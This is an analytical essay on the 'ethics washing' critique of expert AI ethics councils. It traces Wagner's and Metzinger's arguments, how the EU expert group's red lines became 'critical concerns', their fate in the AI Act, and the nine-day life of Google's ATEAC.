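# The "ethics washing" critique of expert AI ethics councils

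## What ethics washing means, and Ben Wagner's argument that ethics replaces law

Ethics washing is the use of ethical debate, principles or councils to look responsible and to delay, avoid or replace binding rules. The term is based on "greenwashing", which describes companies advertising more concern for the environment than they act on. Critics took up the term in 2018 and 2019, when technology companies and governments were publishing principles for artificial intelligence (AI) and appointing experts to advise on them. They argue that an ethics council lets its sponsor look constrained while remaining free to act, and that governments busy with ethics put off making law.

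A company or public authority appoints the members of an expert AI ethics council and sets their task, but it may ignore their advice. The European Commission, which proposes the European Union's laws, has taken advice from the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies (EGE) since 1991, as TU Delft's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* notes. In June 2018 the Commission set up the 52-member High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (HLEG) to write ethics guidelines. FERMA, a federation of European risk managers, welcomed the finished guidelines, saying they were not legally binding but could shape later legislation. Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC) in March 2019 and ended it nine days later.

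Law differs from advice mainly in what can follow a breach. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, could audit an organisation, prosecute it or fine it up to £500,000, according to the list of powers in its press release *Royal Free* (2017). People can also sue an organisation that has infringed their rights. When a sponsor ignores its ethics council, the members can protest or resign, and the matter usually ends there unless staff or newspapers take it up.

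### Where the words come from

Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher and member of the HLEG, made "ethics washing" widely known. *Digital ethicswashing* (Schultz, Conti and Seele, 2024), a systematic literature review, links the term's prominence since 2019 to his criticism of the EU panel. But Metzinger did not coin the term. Ben Wagner, then an assistant professor at Vienna University of Economics and Business, had already used it in the subtitle of a five-page essay, *Ethics as an escape from regulation* (2018). In his first footnote, Wagner credits "ethics-washing" to a talk that Chris Marsden, a scholar of internet law, gave in Cambridge on 29 May 2018. One footnote is weak evidence for a first use, and Marsden may have picked the word up from someone else.

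"Ethics shopping", the other term in Wagner's subtitle, comes from the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies' *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and ‘Autonomous’ Systems* (9 March 2018). The group warned that if countries regulate AI unevenly, developers may move their work to regions with lower ethical standards. Although it was itself an advisory ethics body, it wanted a common framework that included "efficient mechanisms of binding law" to prevent this.

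Later writers used "ethics shopping" to mean choosing among principles as well as places. *Why Talking about ethics is not enough* (2021) describes companies that treat ethical principles as a "menu" and pick those that legitimise what they already do. Wagner also used the phrase more broadly. He cites the EGE as warning of ethics shopping in the Commission's approach to AI guidelines, but the EGE was writing about uneven national rules, a month before the Commission announced its plan.

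### Wagner's argument

Wagner starts by observing that policymakers agreed something had to be done about technology, but few could say what. They turned to ethics because a government that cannot or will not regulate can still discuss values, and companies are glad to join in. He writes that ethics had become the new "industry self-regulation".

Wagner ties this to a broader resistance to regulation in internet policy. The Internet Governance Forum, a United Nations meeting, debates rules but cannot put them into effect. Microsoft had proposed an international agency to identify who was behind cyberattacks, with states in a fairly minor role, and the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had proposed one that left states out. These examples don't concern AI, but Wagner uses them to show how often policy proposals had come to treat the state as part of the problem.

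Wagner's main example is the European Commission's plan for AI. In its April 2018 strategy, the Commission promised an ethical and legal framework in line with the Charter of Fundamental Rights, the EU's bill of rights, which courts apply. AI ethics guidelines were to follow. According to an accompanying memo that Wagner quotes, they would be based on the Charter and build on the EGE's statement. He asks why the Commission would write ethics guidelines based on rights that already exist instead of calling for those rights to be implemented in digital technology.

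Wagner also argues that the EGE's list of principles does not match the Charter. The list includes human dignity but omits freedom of assembly and cultural rights, and it adds sustainability, which he calls "completely unrelated". That last complaint is wrong, or at least too strong, because Article 37 of the Charter mentions sustainable development, though as an aim of EU policy rather than a right that a person could sue to enforce.

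Wagner argues that once the Commission recasts fundamental rights as ethical commitments, they become "potential" rights that nobody can claim. If a company violates one, the person harmed has no legal remedy, because the company has only departed from a guideline. The Commission threatened stricter regulation but did not specify when it would act or what the law would contain. Political scientists call this arrangement, in which private actors regulate themselves under the threat of state intervention, a "shadow of hierarchy". Wagner thinks the Commission would probably intervene only after frequent and well-publicised violations. To show the absurdity of this, he asks whether people who believe in the guidelines ought to violate them often, so that the rights become real sooner.

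Events in 2019 partly supported Wagner's argument. On 8 April the Commission backed the HLEG's seven principles and gave itself a year to see whether companies followed them or whether it needed to regulate, as Agence Europe's *Ethical dimension of artificial intelligence* reported. The Commission turned to ethics first and held law in reserve, as Wagner had predicted, but it set a short deadline for deciding whether to regulate.

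Wagner's phrase about potential rights suggests that people lost protection, when the problem was mostly a failure to add any. The Charter mainly binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law. A person usually needs a more specific statute, such as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), to hold a company to account. Ethics guidelines therefore took away no existing right, and calling for the "implementation" of the Charter would not by itself have constrained any AI developer. Companies were not subject to a statute that applied the Charter's rights to AI, and the worry is that guidelines made this gap easier to accept. Wagner seems to see the need for such a statute, since he calls legislative detail "urgently necessary".

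His company example is Google DeepMind, the London AI laboratory. Wagner reports that a member of DeepMind's ethics team kept stressing on a conference panel how ethically the company behaved. She blamed the British government for the sharing of 1.6 million people's health data without a legal basis. DataEthics' *Ethics Washing Is When Ethics is A Substitute for Regulation* quotes an earlier wording of the essay that places the panel at the Conference on World Affairs in 2018.

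From October 2015, the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, a hospital group, sent DeepMind identifiable patient records without the patients' knowledge. The records were used to develop Streams, an app for detecting acute kidney injury. *Private by default*, an article on secondary uses of patient data, recounts that the details came out only because the journalist Hal Hodson revealed that the records would include HIV status, drug overdoses and abortions. In July 2017 the ICO ruled that the Trust had failed to comply with data protection law and asked it to establish a proper legal basis for the project.

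Two details complicate Wagner's account. The regulator ruled against the hospitals, which had supplied the data, and not against DeepMind. After the ruling, DeepMind issued a press release accepting that it had got things wrong, according to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Prismall v Google UK Ltd* (Sharp, Davies and Dingemans, 2024). If Wagner heard the panellist correctly, she defended DeepMind more strongly than the company had defended itself.

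The case also fits poorly with the claim that ethics *replaces* law, because a law already applied, though it had limited effect. The ICO asked the Trust to sign an undertaking, which is a formal promise and not one of the regulator's statutory powers. Andrew Prismall, a patient, then sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of all 1.6 million people. The High Court struck out the claim in 2023, and the Court of Appeal upheld that decision in December 2024 because, under the approach both sides accepted, every member of the group needed a realistic prospect of winning. The Court of Appeal noted that individual patients might still have valid claims if they were not out of time. Patients got little from the regulator or the courts, but the law did provide an investigation and a hearing, which a broken ethical commitment would not have done.

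### Six criteria for a "thick" approach

Wagner objects to using ethics as a substitute for law, which he thinks damages both. He grants that his complaint is unfair to the many people who think hard about ethical frameworks for technology, and he holds that law and ethics can work together, especially in product design. His targets are a company's claims about itself and the Commission's planned guidelines. He barely discusses councils, except for the EGE as a source of principles.

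To tell serious approaches from decorative ones, he separates "thick" from "thin" and gives six minimum criteria for a thick one. He wrote them for frameworks of any kind, ethical or rights-based, but they carry over to a council without much strain:

1. *External participation, early and regular, by all relevant stakeholders.* A council would have to hear from the people a product affects while the sponsor can still change it. In the Royal Free case that means patients, before the data moved.
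2. *A mechanism for external, independent oversight, which need not be public.* Someone the sponsor does not control would check the council's work and what the sponsor did with it. A council whose members serve at the sponsor's pleasure cannot supply this oversight by itself.
3. *Transparent procedures on why decisions were taken.* The council would publish its advice, or at least its reasons, and the sponsor would explain any refusal to follow it.
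4. *A stable, non-arbitrary list of standards, with a plausible justification for the values chosen.* The council would fix its standards before it saw the cases. This is the guard against ethics shopping.
5. *No substitution of ethics for fundamental or human rights.* A council could ask for more than the law does but could never trade a legal right against a benefit, and its approval would be no defence to a breach.
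6. *A clear statement of how the commitments relate to existing law, above all where the two conflict.* The council's founding document would settle what members do when they find a probable breach, for instance whether they may go to the regulator.

Wagner concludes that DeepMind and the Commission both fell short on many of these, though he does not go through them one by one. In the Commission's case, he was judging a plan.

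The list has a gap when applied to councils, because none of its six items obliges the sponsor to do what the council recommends. A company could consult widely, publish every opinion, submit to outside review and then launch the product anyway. In *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, a study of corporate ethics offices, Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025) address this gap by asking whether the office can refuse to approve a project or require substantial changes, and whether it has ever done so.

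### Cover and delay, intent and effect

Metzinger's definition is narrower than most that followed. In a slide presentation on 19 March 2019, he defined ethics washing as organising and cultivating ethical debates to delay, postpone, avoid, deter from or substitute for policymaking or regulation. According to Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019), he repeated most of this definition to university leaders in Paris the next month and told them the practice had become an "industry".

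Metzinger's definition differs from Wagner's account because the words "in order to" require somebody who wants to delay regulation. On Wagner's account, a government that fails to agree on a law and settles for guidelines has let ethics replace law, even if everyone involved meant well.

It also leaves out appearances, which Metzinger criticized just as strongly. In an April 2019 op-ed, excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he described ethics debates as "elegant public decorations" for an investment strategy. In another passage, he wrote that industry cultivates such debates "to buy time", which the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström quoted with approval in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019). These are separate accusations. The first, the cover claim, is that an ethics body makes its sponsor look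 constrained without constraining it, and the second, the delay claim, is that an ethics body postpones, weakens or replaces binding law.

Most definitions of ethics washing emphasize either public relations or avoiding regulation. Biddle and colleagues found only 20 English-language documents on ethics washing in the academic database Web of Science as of April 2024, and sorted the definitions in them and in a few related works. Seven works include public relations as an aim and eight include forestalling regulation; only one, by Papyshev and Yarime, includes both. Floridi (2019), a philosopher who also sat on the HLEG, listed "ethics bluewashing" and "ethics lobbying" as distinct risks. *Why Talking about ethics is not enough* explains bluewashing as cosmetic measures and lobbying as the use of self-regulation to delay or prevent legislation.

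The meaning of "ethics washing" has shifted towards using ethics as cover, and none of the three definitions below mentions delayed legislation. Harcourt (2026), in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, uses the term for seeming to take a worry about AI seriously and then dismissing it with "a meaningless kitemark". *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, applies it where ethics becomes a reputational asset instead of a binding constraint. In Daily Nous' *When There's no Fun in Funding*, a group of ethicists apply it to researchers who are enlisted by a sponsor but cannot change anything.

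The cover claim and the delay claim need different evidence. Someone who makes the cover claim has to show what the council was able to do, whether the sponsor ever changed a plan on its advice, and whether the public or lawmakers were reassured by its existence. Wagner's DeepMind anecdote bears on this claim, but it is a small piece of evidence because it reports only one employee's answer. The delay claim needs legislative timetables, lobbying records and some account of the law that would otherwise have been passed. Either claim can be true without the other. A powerless council doesn't delay legislation if no lawmaker notices it. A council with a real veto inside one company might hold legislation back quite effectively, because it would give lawmakers a respectable reason to wait.

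Proof of intent has to come from what people inside the industry wrote or said, and some evidence of this kind exists. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) quotes an ethnography of Silicon Valley in which speakers at ethics events routinely present ethics as the self-regulation needed "to stave off increased governmental regulation". The same paper cites Rodrigo Ochigame, who had worked in an AI ethics group at the MIT Media Lab and wrote in December 2019 that talk of "ethical AI" was strategically aligned with an industry effort to avoid enforceable restrictions. This is decent evidence about the culture around the industry, but it does not show that any particular company founded its council to avoid regulation.

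Christoph Lütge thought motives did not matter. He headed an AI ethics centre at the Technical University of Munich that Facebook had funded with $7.5 million, and he replied to such criticism that "what counts for ethics is the outcome", Times Higher Education reported. He had an obvious interest in that answer, but it is reasonable. Judged by outcomes, a council founded cynically might still do good if the company took its advice, and a sincere one might do harm by delaying a law that people needed.

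Biddle and colleagues also set motives aside. They define ethics washing by behaviour that falls short of the commitments an organisation advertises, because outsiders can observe behaviour. This definition works well enough when ethics serves as cover, but delay is harder to establish from behaviour alone, since it requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. The EU adopted its binding AI Act in 2024, so critics of the Commission cannot claim that ethics guidelines prevented legislation. They would have to show that the Act would have come sooner or been stronger without the guidelines.

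## How the EU expert group lost its red lines, and Metzinger's charge

The European Commission asked the HLEG first to write ethics guidelines for organisations that develop or use AI, and then to advise EU institutions and member states on policy and investment, including whether they needed new laws. Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group at the Commission, defends the process in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. She points out that the Commission asked for non-binding guidelines and that its expert groups have no power to make binding rules, so critics were wrong to blame the members for the text's legal status. That is a fair defence of the members, but it doesn't answer Wagner, who criticised the Commission's choice of task.

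### Who sat in the group

Slides by Metzinger (2019) divide the 52 members into 23 from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society, and note that only four were philosophers. The journalists Klöver and Fanta interviewed members for *No red lines* and counted 26 industry representatives, half the group. They included lobby associations, which the slides presumably list under civil society. EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022) also counts 26 members from business, but out of 56, and only six from civil society.

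Google, IBM, Nokia and Airbus had seats on the group. The software company SAP had three links to it, according to Klöver and Fanta: its own AI expert, the lobby association Digitaleurope, and the group's chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, who sat on SAP's supervisory board. Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC, complained that the group had no academic expert on data protection. EUobserver reports that internal documents show the Commission had first planned for more civil society members and fewer from companies. The European Trade Union Confederation joined only when one of its member unions gave up a seat.

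Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, Digitaleurope's director and a member of the group, called it "very diverse". A Commission spokesperson explained the shortage of ethicists by saying its work "didn't only focus on ethics". Smuha adds that companies belonged in the group because they would be applying the guidelines voluntarily.

Her better argument is that the group adopted its documents by consensus, so no set of members could impose its views, and anyone could refuse to sign and write a dissent. Nobody did, including Metzinger. But consensus also lets members block wording they dislike, and somebody will usually dislike an absolute prohibition. A few members who were ready to walk out could therefore matter more than the 26 seats.

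### From red lines to "critical concerns"

Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online fashion retailer Zalando, were responsible for defining the red lines. According to Klöver and Fanta, after several workshops they proposed to rule out research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring of the kind associated with China, automated facial identification, and AI systems that operate in disguise. *Eine Frage der Ethik* (Hegemann 2019) gives a somewhat different list, which includes artificial consciousness and AI decisions that experts cannot trace. Bergmann came from industry, so industry members did not all see the matter the same way.

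The red lines disappeared before the public could comment on them as an official proposal. According to the law firm Freshfields, a leaked draft had listed AI uses that "should not happen on EU-territory" under the heading of red lines. In the public draft of 18 December 2018, the High-Level Expert Group on AI called its list "critical concerns raised by AI" and admitted that members had not agreed how far these uses were a concern. That draft received more than 500 comments, according to the official page for the group's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019).

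The December draft is inconsistent, which suggests that several people wrote it. In a passage on citizens' rights, the High-Level Expert Group on AI wrote that people should "never be subject to systematic scoring by government". Five pages later, among its concerns, the group objected to mass scoring "especially" where this was disproportionate or lacked a legitimate purpose. It said that autonomous weapons could reduce collateral damage, then backed the European Parliament's call for a binding position on them. The group was firmest on covert AI, writing that a human "always has to know" whether the other party is a machine.

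Klöver and Fanta found that the final guidelines of April 2019 contained neither the term "red lines" nor "non-negotiable". The guidelines referred instead to "concerns", and to "tensions" between principles that developers should weigh and document. Metzinger told them that no non-negotiable principle was left, which is a slight overstatement. Smuha quotes a passage from the final text under which certain rights "are absolute and cannot be subject to a balancing exercise", with human dignity as the example. Under the guidelines, if no acceptable trade-off exists, the system should not go ahead in that form. The group kept the idea of an absolute limit but dropped the list of uses that would cross it. Developers therefore have to judge whether their own products cross the limit, although red lines are supposed to take that decision away from them.

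Metzinger told EUobserver that Ala-Pietilä, a former Nokia executive, instructed him to remove every reference to "non-negotiable" uses. He said industry representatives had delivered an ultimatum: "this word will not be in the document, or we are leaving." Pachl separately told Klöver and Fanta that Bonefeld-Dahl had made sure the term "red lines" was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to them.

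The leaked draft confirms that the red lines existed and were later removed. The evidence for why they were removed comes mainly from two members who disliked the result. Their accounts are consistent with each other, and the deletion is hard to explain without strong opposition from somewhere, so they are probably right about industry's part in it. But industry did not get everything it wanted. When Google's representative, Jacob Uszkoreit, proposed copying part of Google's own ethics guidelines into the text, other members refused.

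### Metzinger's op-ed

Metzinger published his charge in the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* as the Commission presented the guidelines. In the excerpts that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduces, he calls "trustworthy AI" "conceptual nonsense". He argues that only people can be trustworthy, and that an untrustworthy company or government that owns good, robust AI will behave unethically more effectively.

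Smuha answers that the group dealt with this objection in the final version. It added a paragraph explaining that trustworthiness covers all the people and processes around a system throughout its life. This repairs the definition but does little about the untrustworthy company, since the practical tool that came with the guidelines is a checklist for self-assessment. Metzinger later softened his criticism. In 2020, he and Mark Coeckelbergh, another philosopher in the group, repeated the conceptual complaint in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, but called the Commission's sustained emphasis on trustworthiness "ethically laudable".

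He also called the guidelines "deliberately vague", which is true mainly of the passages where the prohibitions used to be. Klöver and Fanta, who were critical of the result, still found much of the text "remarkably concrete". For instance, the group wanted developers to assess effects on fundamental rights before building a system, and wanted people to be able to demand an explanation when an AI system has a decisive effect on their lives.

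Metzinger was not proud of the compromise, but he thought it was the best document in the world on the subject and that the United States and China had nothing comparable. In a passage quoted by Häggström, who had helped him with text that the group did not use, he called its legal anchoring in European values "excellent". He complained that decent principles had lost their substance when it came to concrete applications and long-term risks. His overall view gives little support to dismissing the whole exercise as theatre.

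### The footnote on long-term risks

The removal of the passage on long-term risks does not fit the claim of industry capture. In the December draft, the High-Level Expert Group on AI named artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents (systems that form and act on their own moral judgements) and AI that improves itself without supervision. The group thought these improbable from the perspective of the time but potentially very harmful, and wanted research to reduce the uncertainty. The final guidelines keep a footnote stating that some members consider such things long-term risks and "many others consider this unrealistic".

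Klöver and Fanta report that two academics, the AI ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, had threatened to withdraw if the passage stayed. Their article quotes neither of them and relies heavily on Metzinger, who had lost the argument. Smuha names nobody but supports the outline of their account. She writes that members fought over this topic until the last hour of the last meeting, and that on the most controversial points they often did not split by stakeholder group.

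If the report is accurate, two academics made the same threat that Metzinger attributes to industry, and also got their way. The consensus rule explains both deletions better than the number of company seats does. EU lawmakers later returned to the subject the group had reduced to a footnote. Recital 110 of the AI Act mentions problems of control and self-replicating models among the possible risks of powerful general-purpose AI.

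### Would universities have done better?

Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that he wanted rules that are "binding, enforceable and democratically fully legitimised". He also wanted universities to take the ethics debate out of industry's hands. In his slides, he proposed spending 12.5% of the investment on a European ethics hub and a teaching network across all European universities. The HLEG later made a similar recommendation for 720 professorships in AI ethics, one for every major European university. In *Geist aus der Flasche* (Forschung & Lehre, 2021), Metzinger said the draft AI law ignored the idea completely, though a law on AI products was an unlikely place to create professorships. He represented the European University Association in the group, so he was asking for money for the institutions he represented.

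The larger difficulty is that companies already pay for much university research. EUobserver found that at least nine of the group's academic and civil society members belonged to institutions with funding ties to big technology companies. Google and Microsoft funded Floridi's laboratory at Oxford. Andrea Renda, another member, held the "Google Chair of Digital Innovation" at the College of Europe throughout his time in the group. Both denied any conflict of interest. Floridi said he worked with "full academic freedom", and Renda said Google had taken no part in selecting him. The Commission refused to release the experts' declarations of independence, saying they contained personal data, so outsiders cannot check what members disclosed.

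Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Toronto suggested to EUobserver that such money could matter even if every professor is honest, because critics of the companies are less likely to apply for posts the companies fund. That would make friendly views more common among the experts governments choose from.

An institution's funding is still weak evidence about any one person. The digital rights group Access Now takes money from technology companies, yet it pushed for red lines as a member of the HLEG. Sabine Köszegi, who described the anger at the proposal to copy Google's text, teaches at TU Vienna, which is on EUobserver's list of institutions with such ties. But the funding does undermine the assumption that a university is neutral by default. At the conference where Metzinger made his appeal, Magnus Rattray of the University of Manchester said he would rather see big technology companies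 pay tax and governments fund the research centres, Times Higher Education reported. Metzinger's 12.5% would also have been public money, and without it his second remedy looks weak.

### What became of the red lines in law

The High-Level Expert Group on AI published its *Policy and investment recommendations for trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* on 26 June 2019, eleven weeks after the guidelines. ALLAI, an organisation that Dignum co-founded, lists a ban on AI-enabled mass scoring of individuals first in its summary, *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*. The expert group also warned governments that pervasive AI surveillance would be "extremely dangerous if pushed to extreme levels" (quoted in VentureBeat, 2019). According to Smuha, it asked the Commission to consider mandatory traceability, auditability and advance oversight for systems that could significantly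 affect people's lives.

Half the group came from industry, and it had just removed the words "red lines", yet it recommended a ban. This was probably partly because the guidelines were advice to companies, whereas the recommendations were advice to governments, and few European companies stood to lose much from a ban on mass scoring. Members who wanted stricter rules were only partly satisfied. Access Now applauded the proposed ban and the call for specific criteria for red lines, but objected that the overriding aim was to spread AI as quickly as possible. Pachl called the advice on regulation "rather watered-down".

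The table follows the four proposed red lines through the group's two documents and into the AI Act.

| Proposed red line | Guidelines, April 2019 | Recommendations, June 2019 | AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research on autonomous weapons | Critical concern; support for the European Parliament's call for a binding position | Opposition to lethal autonomous weapons | No rule: Article 2 excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes |
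| Citizen scoring | Critical concern; scoring needs a clear justification | Ban on mass-scale scoring | Article 5 bans social scoring, by public or private bodies, that leads to unjustified or out-of-context harm |
| Automated facial identification | Critical concern; use should be proportionate | Stronger limits on biometrics | Article 5 bans live facial identification by police in public places, with exceptions such as searches for missing people; other uses face lighter rules |
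| Covert AI | Critical concern; people should know when they are dealing with a machine | Possible duty for AI systems to identify themselves | Article 50 requires disclosure, unless the fact is obvious; an exception covers some crime-fighting systems |

None of the four was banned absolutely, as a strict red line would require, though citizen scoring came closest. Live facial identification is banned in principle, but with exceptions for police work, where governments most want to use it. A disclosure duty for covert AI achieves nearly everything Metzinger and Bergmann could have wanted from a ban.

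Autonomous weapons are the clearest case of a lost red line. Metzinger told Forschung & Lehre that the drafters had disposed of the issue in a single sentence, which he blamed on the arms lobby. He offered no evidence for that, and there is a more ordinary explanation. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and EU lawmakers gave this as one reason for the exclusion in recital 24. Metzinger himself recalled that some HLEG members had wanted to leave the matter to national governments. The arms industry may have welcomed the result without having needed to lobby for it.

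Recital 27 of the Act recalls the HLEG's 2019 guidelines and restates their seven principles, which it describes as non-binding. According to EUobserver, the Commission had used only five of the seven in its 2021 proposal and explained in a footnote that environmental and social well-being were "too vague for a legal act". This is decent evidence that the drafters consulted the group's text, but weaker evidence that the bans came from the group, because the European Parliament, civil society organisations and the EGE were pressing some of the same points.

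### Did the group delay the law?

Klöver and Fanta's evidence for delay is that the HLEG stopped discussing legislation in November 2018 because it feared that the guidelines would be late. The work was still on hold when they wrote in April 2019. They thought this suited Digitaleurope, which saw little need for stricter laws. But the delay was short. Freshfields had expected the policy recommendations in May 2019, and they appeared in late June. The pause may have hurt the quality of the recommendations, since members had less time to argue about law.

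A more serious candidate is the Commission's year-long trial of the guidelines, in which organisations tested the checklist until December 2019. Smuha praises the trial as an alternative to "rushing into a regulatory process". Critics could cite that remark as a clear statement that the Commission was trying ethics before regulation.

A bill probably would not have come in 2019 otherwise. The Commission then in office was near the end of its term, and Metzinger wrote in his op-ed that, realistically, only the next one could draw red lines. Its incoming president, Ursula von der Leyen, then promised to propose AI legislation within her first 100 days, while the trial was still running. In February 2020 she delivered a White Paper, a consultation document, instead. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, two years after the guidelines, and the Act entered into force in August 2024.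 Negotiating the bill took more than three of those five years, after the HLEG had finished its work.

Metzinger and Coeckelbergh's complaint about the White Paper is also hard to reconcile with the delay claim. In Tagesspiegel Background, they protested that the Commission had written it without direct input from the group and published it before the group had delivered its final results. Members had to read about it in the press. They reported that colleagues had criticized it for, among other things, coming "too soon". They concluded that the few ethicists in the group had been "nothing but a fig leaf".

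If they were right, the Commission was not waiting for its ethicists in early 2020, so the group could not have been holding it back. Their account gives much better support to the claim that the group served as cover, because the Commission got credit for consulting ethicists and felt free to proceed without them. Even so, they welcomed the White Paper's plan to assess high-risk AI before sale, which resembles the advance oversight the HLEG had asked for in June 2019.

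The HLEG cannot be shown to have caused the AI Act or sped it up, but it probably influenced the Act's vocabulary and some of its requirements. The trial period may have slowed the law by some months, though von der Leyen made her promise before it ended. Later delays had other causes. The bans have applied since February 2025, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems, most of which were due in August 2026, to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready.

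## Company councils that advise but do not decide: Google and OpenAI

The HLEG's members wrote their own text and could refuse to sign it, which gave a few determined people bargaining power. Members of a company's council rarely have any, because the company chooses them, can ignore their advice, decides how much of it the public sees, and can end the council at any time. Google and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, both set up councils on these terms. Google closed its council before the members had met. OpenAI's council lasted longer and opposed one of the company's products.

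### Nine days in spring 2019

Google published a set of AI Principles in June 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone images with AI. It later created the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC) to advise on hard cases under those principles. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, named the eight members on 26 March 2019 in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*. The council was to meet four times that year, starting in April, to discuss topics such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. Google planned to publish a report summarising the discussions. Walker did not promise that Google would follow the council's recommendations or give reasons for rejecting them.

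The members included the AI researcher Joanna Bryson, the privacy economist Alessandro Acquisti and Luciano Floridi, who was also on the HLEG. The appointments of Kay Coles James and Dyan Gibbens caused immediate controversy. James was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank. Gibbens ran Trumbull, a company that develops autonomous systems for the defence industry, and her appointment reopened the argument about Maven.

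Acquisti withdrew on 30 March, saying he did not believe ATEAC was "the right forum" for him. On 1 April a group of Google employees published an open letter demanding James's removal. They called her "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant" and cited her tweets against the Equality Act, a bill to prohibit discrimination based on sex, sexual orientation and gender identity (Kowitt, *Google Workers Want Heritage Foundation President with ‘Anti-LGBTQ’ Views Off A.I. Council*, 2019). By late that afternoon 855 employees and 143 other people had signed (MIT Technology Review, *Google employees are lining up to trash Google’s AI ethics council*, 2019). As more people signed, the reported counts rose. Common Dreams later reported nearly 2,500 employees, while the organisers gave "over 2300" in their victory message.

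Floridi said that asking for James's advice was "a grave error". In a statement reproduced in Boing Boing's *Googler uprising leads to shut down of AI ethics committee*, he said he hoped she would resign and had personally recommended that Google remove her. On 4 April, Google ended the whole council instead of doing what Floridi recommended or what the petition demanded. In a note added to Walker's announcement, it wrote that "in the current environment, ATEAC can't function as we wanted".

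### The wrong members, or too little power?

The immediate cause of the collapse was the choice of members. The petitioners wanted James removed, and a council with the same weak powers but less divisive members would probably have met in April as planned. Giving ATEAC more power might even have made the dispute worse, because employees would have had more reason to fear James if she could block or approve products.

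It is unclear why Google chose her. MIT Technology Review suggested that the company may have wanted to appease its right-wing critics, a guess based on its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, meeting President Trump at about the same time. Bryson says Google told her it wanted people who knew things the company did not, differed widely from one another, and would speak bluntly but also listen. Either or both accounts could be true. Google had published no selection criteria, so employees had to infer its reasons from the list of names.

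Other critics thought ATEAC would have achieved little whoever sat on it. Several wrote in MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*, a collection of advice from outside experts. Rashida Richardson of the AI Now Institute argued that an ethics board needs public accountability and "real oversight authority", and that without openness about its role nobody can tell whether it offers moral guidance or is a "rubber stamp". Irina Raicu, who directs an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, argued that four meetings a year were unlikely to change the direction of research or development, because software teams revise their products continuously.

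Evan Selinger, a philosopher at Rochester Institute of Technology, thought the problem started with Google's AI Principles. People in universities, civil society and technology companies had told him that Google could interpret the principles flexibly enough to protect its long-term growth, partly because it had never properly defined what would happen after a violation. A council advising on these principles would face the same problem, and Selinger worried that a badly designed one could become part of an "ethics-washing machine".

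After the cancellation, the AI researcher Meredith Whittaker used the same word when she praised the people who had demanded "tech ethics that center justice, not ethics-washing that makes room for bigotry", as Common Dreams reported. Her complaint is partly about the council's membership. Choosing members more carefully would have addressed that part, but not Richardson's and Selinger's objections.

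The council's lack of power explains how it ended better than it explains why people protested. Its members had no fixed term that Google had to honour and no say in whether the council continued. Google did not act on Floridi's private recommendation, but a petition from its staff, on whom it depends to build its products, led it to close the council within four days. Even the petitioners, who celebrated the result, did not get exactly what they had asked for.

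### Bryson's defence

Bryson, then at the University of Bath, did not resign. In *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC*, she argues that critics misunderstood the project. ATEAC was an "advanced technology external advisory council, not an ethics board", so its members didn't all need to know ethics. Google never meant to give it executive control. The company wanted outsiders to look for weaknesses in policies it had drafted, and it had set aside a full day of the first meeting for a proposed policy on face recognition. Bryson had planned to ask whether the policy also covered identifying things about people from other cues, such as posture, voice and laughter.

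She is right about the name, but that doesn't settle much. Walker had described the AI Principles as "an ethical charter" and asked the council to consider the hardest problems arising under them, which most people would call ethics. On control, she concedes the critics' main factual claim but denies that it describes a fault. Companies often hire consultants without promising to obey them, but they don't usually announce them at a technology conference with a list of distinguished names. That publicity makes the claim that the council served as cover worth considering.

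The day on face recognition is a better answer to the critics, especially Raicu. Eight outspoken people reviewing a draft policy might have found real mistakes while Google could still fix them. Bryson thought they might even have reached a consensus that the company could act on. She concluded that everyone would be less safe without that meeting, including the disadvantaged groups in whose name people had attacked ATEAC.

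She also argues that technology companies must comply with laws once they are passed but "can't just sit and wait" for them. Wagner could accept this, as long as lawmakers did not treat a company's policy as a reason to delay legislation. No one has shown that ATEAC caused any lawmaker to delay, and it hardly could have in the nine days it existed.

The council never met, so nobody knows whether its advice would have been good or whether Google would have followed it. Its short existence shows how little Google had committed to. The council failed badly as cover, since it brought the company far more hostile attention than having no council would have. The technology writer Adam Greenfield, who did not expect any such panel ever to stand in the way of the market, thought the loss of the "fig leaf" might be for the best.

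### Google rewrites the principles

Google's 2018 AI principles contained a passage headed "AI applications we will not pursue", which ruled out weapons and other technologies likely to cause overall harm. Love, Solon and Alba (2025), in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*, compared screenshots of the old and new pages and found that Google had removed the passage. Google had also promised not to build technology for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) confirms that Google dropped this pledge in the same revision, on 4 February 2025.

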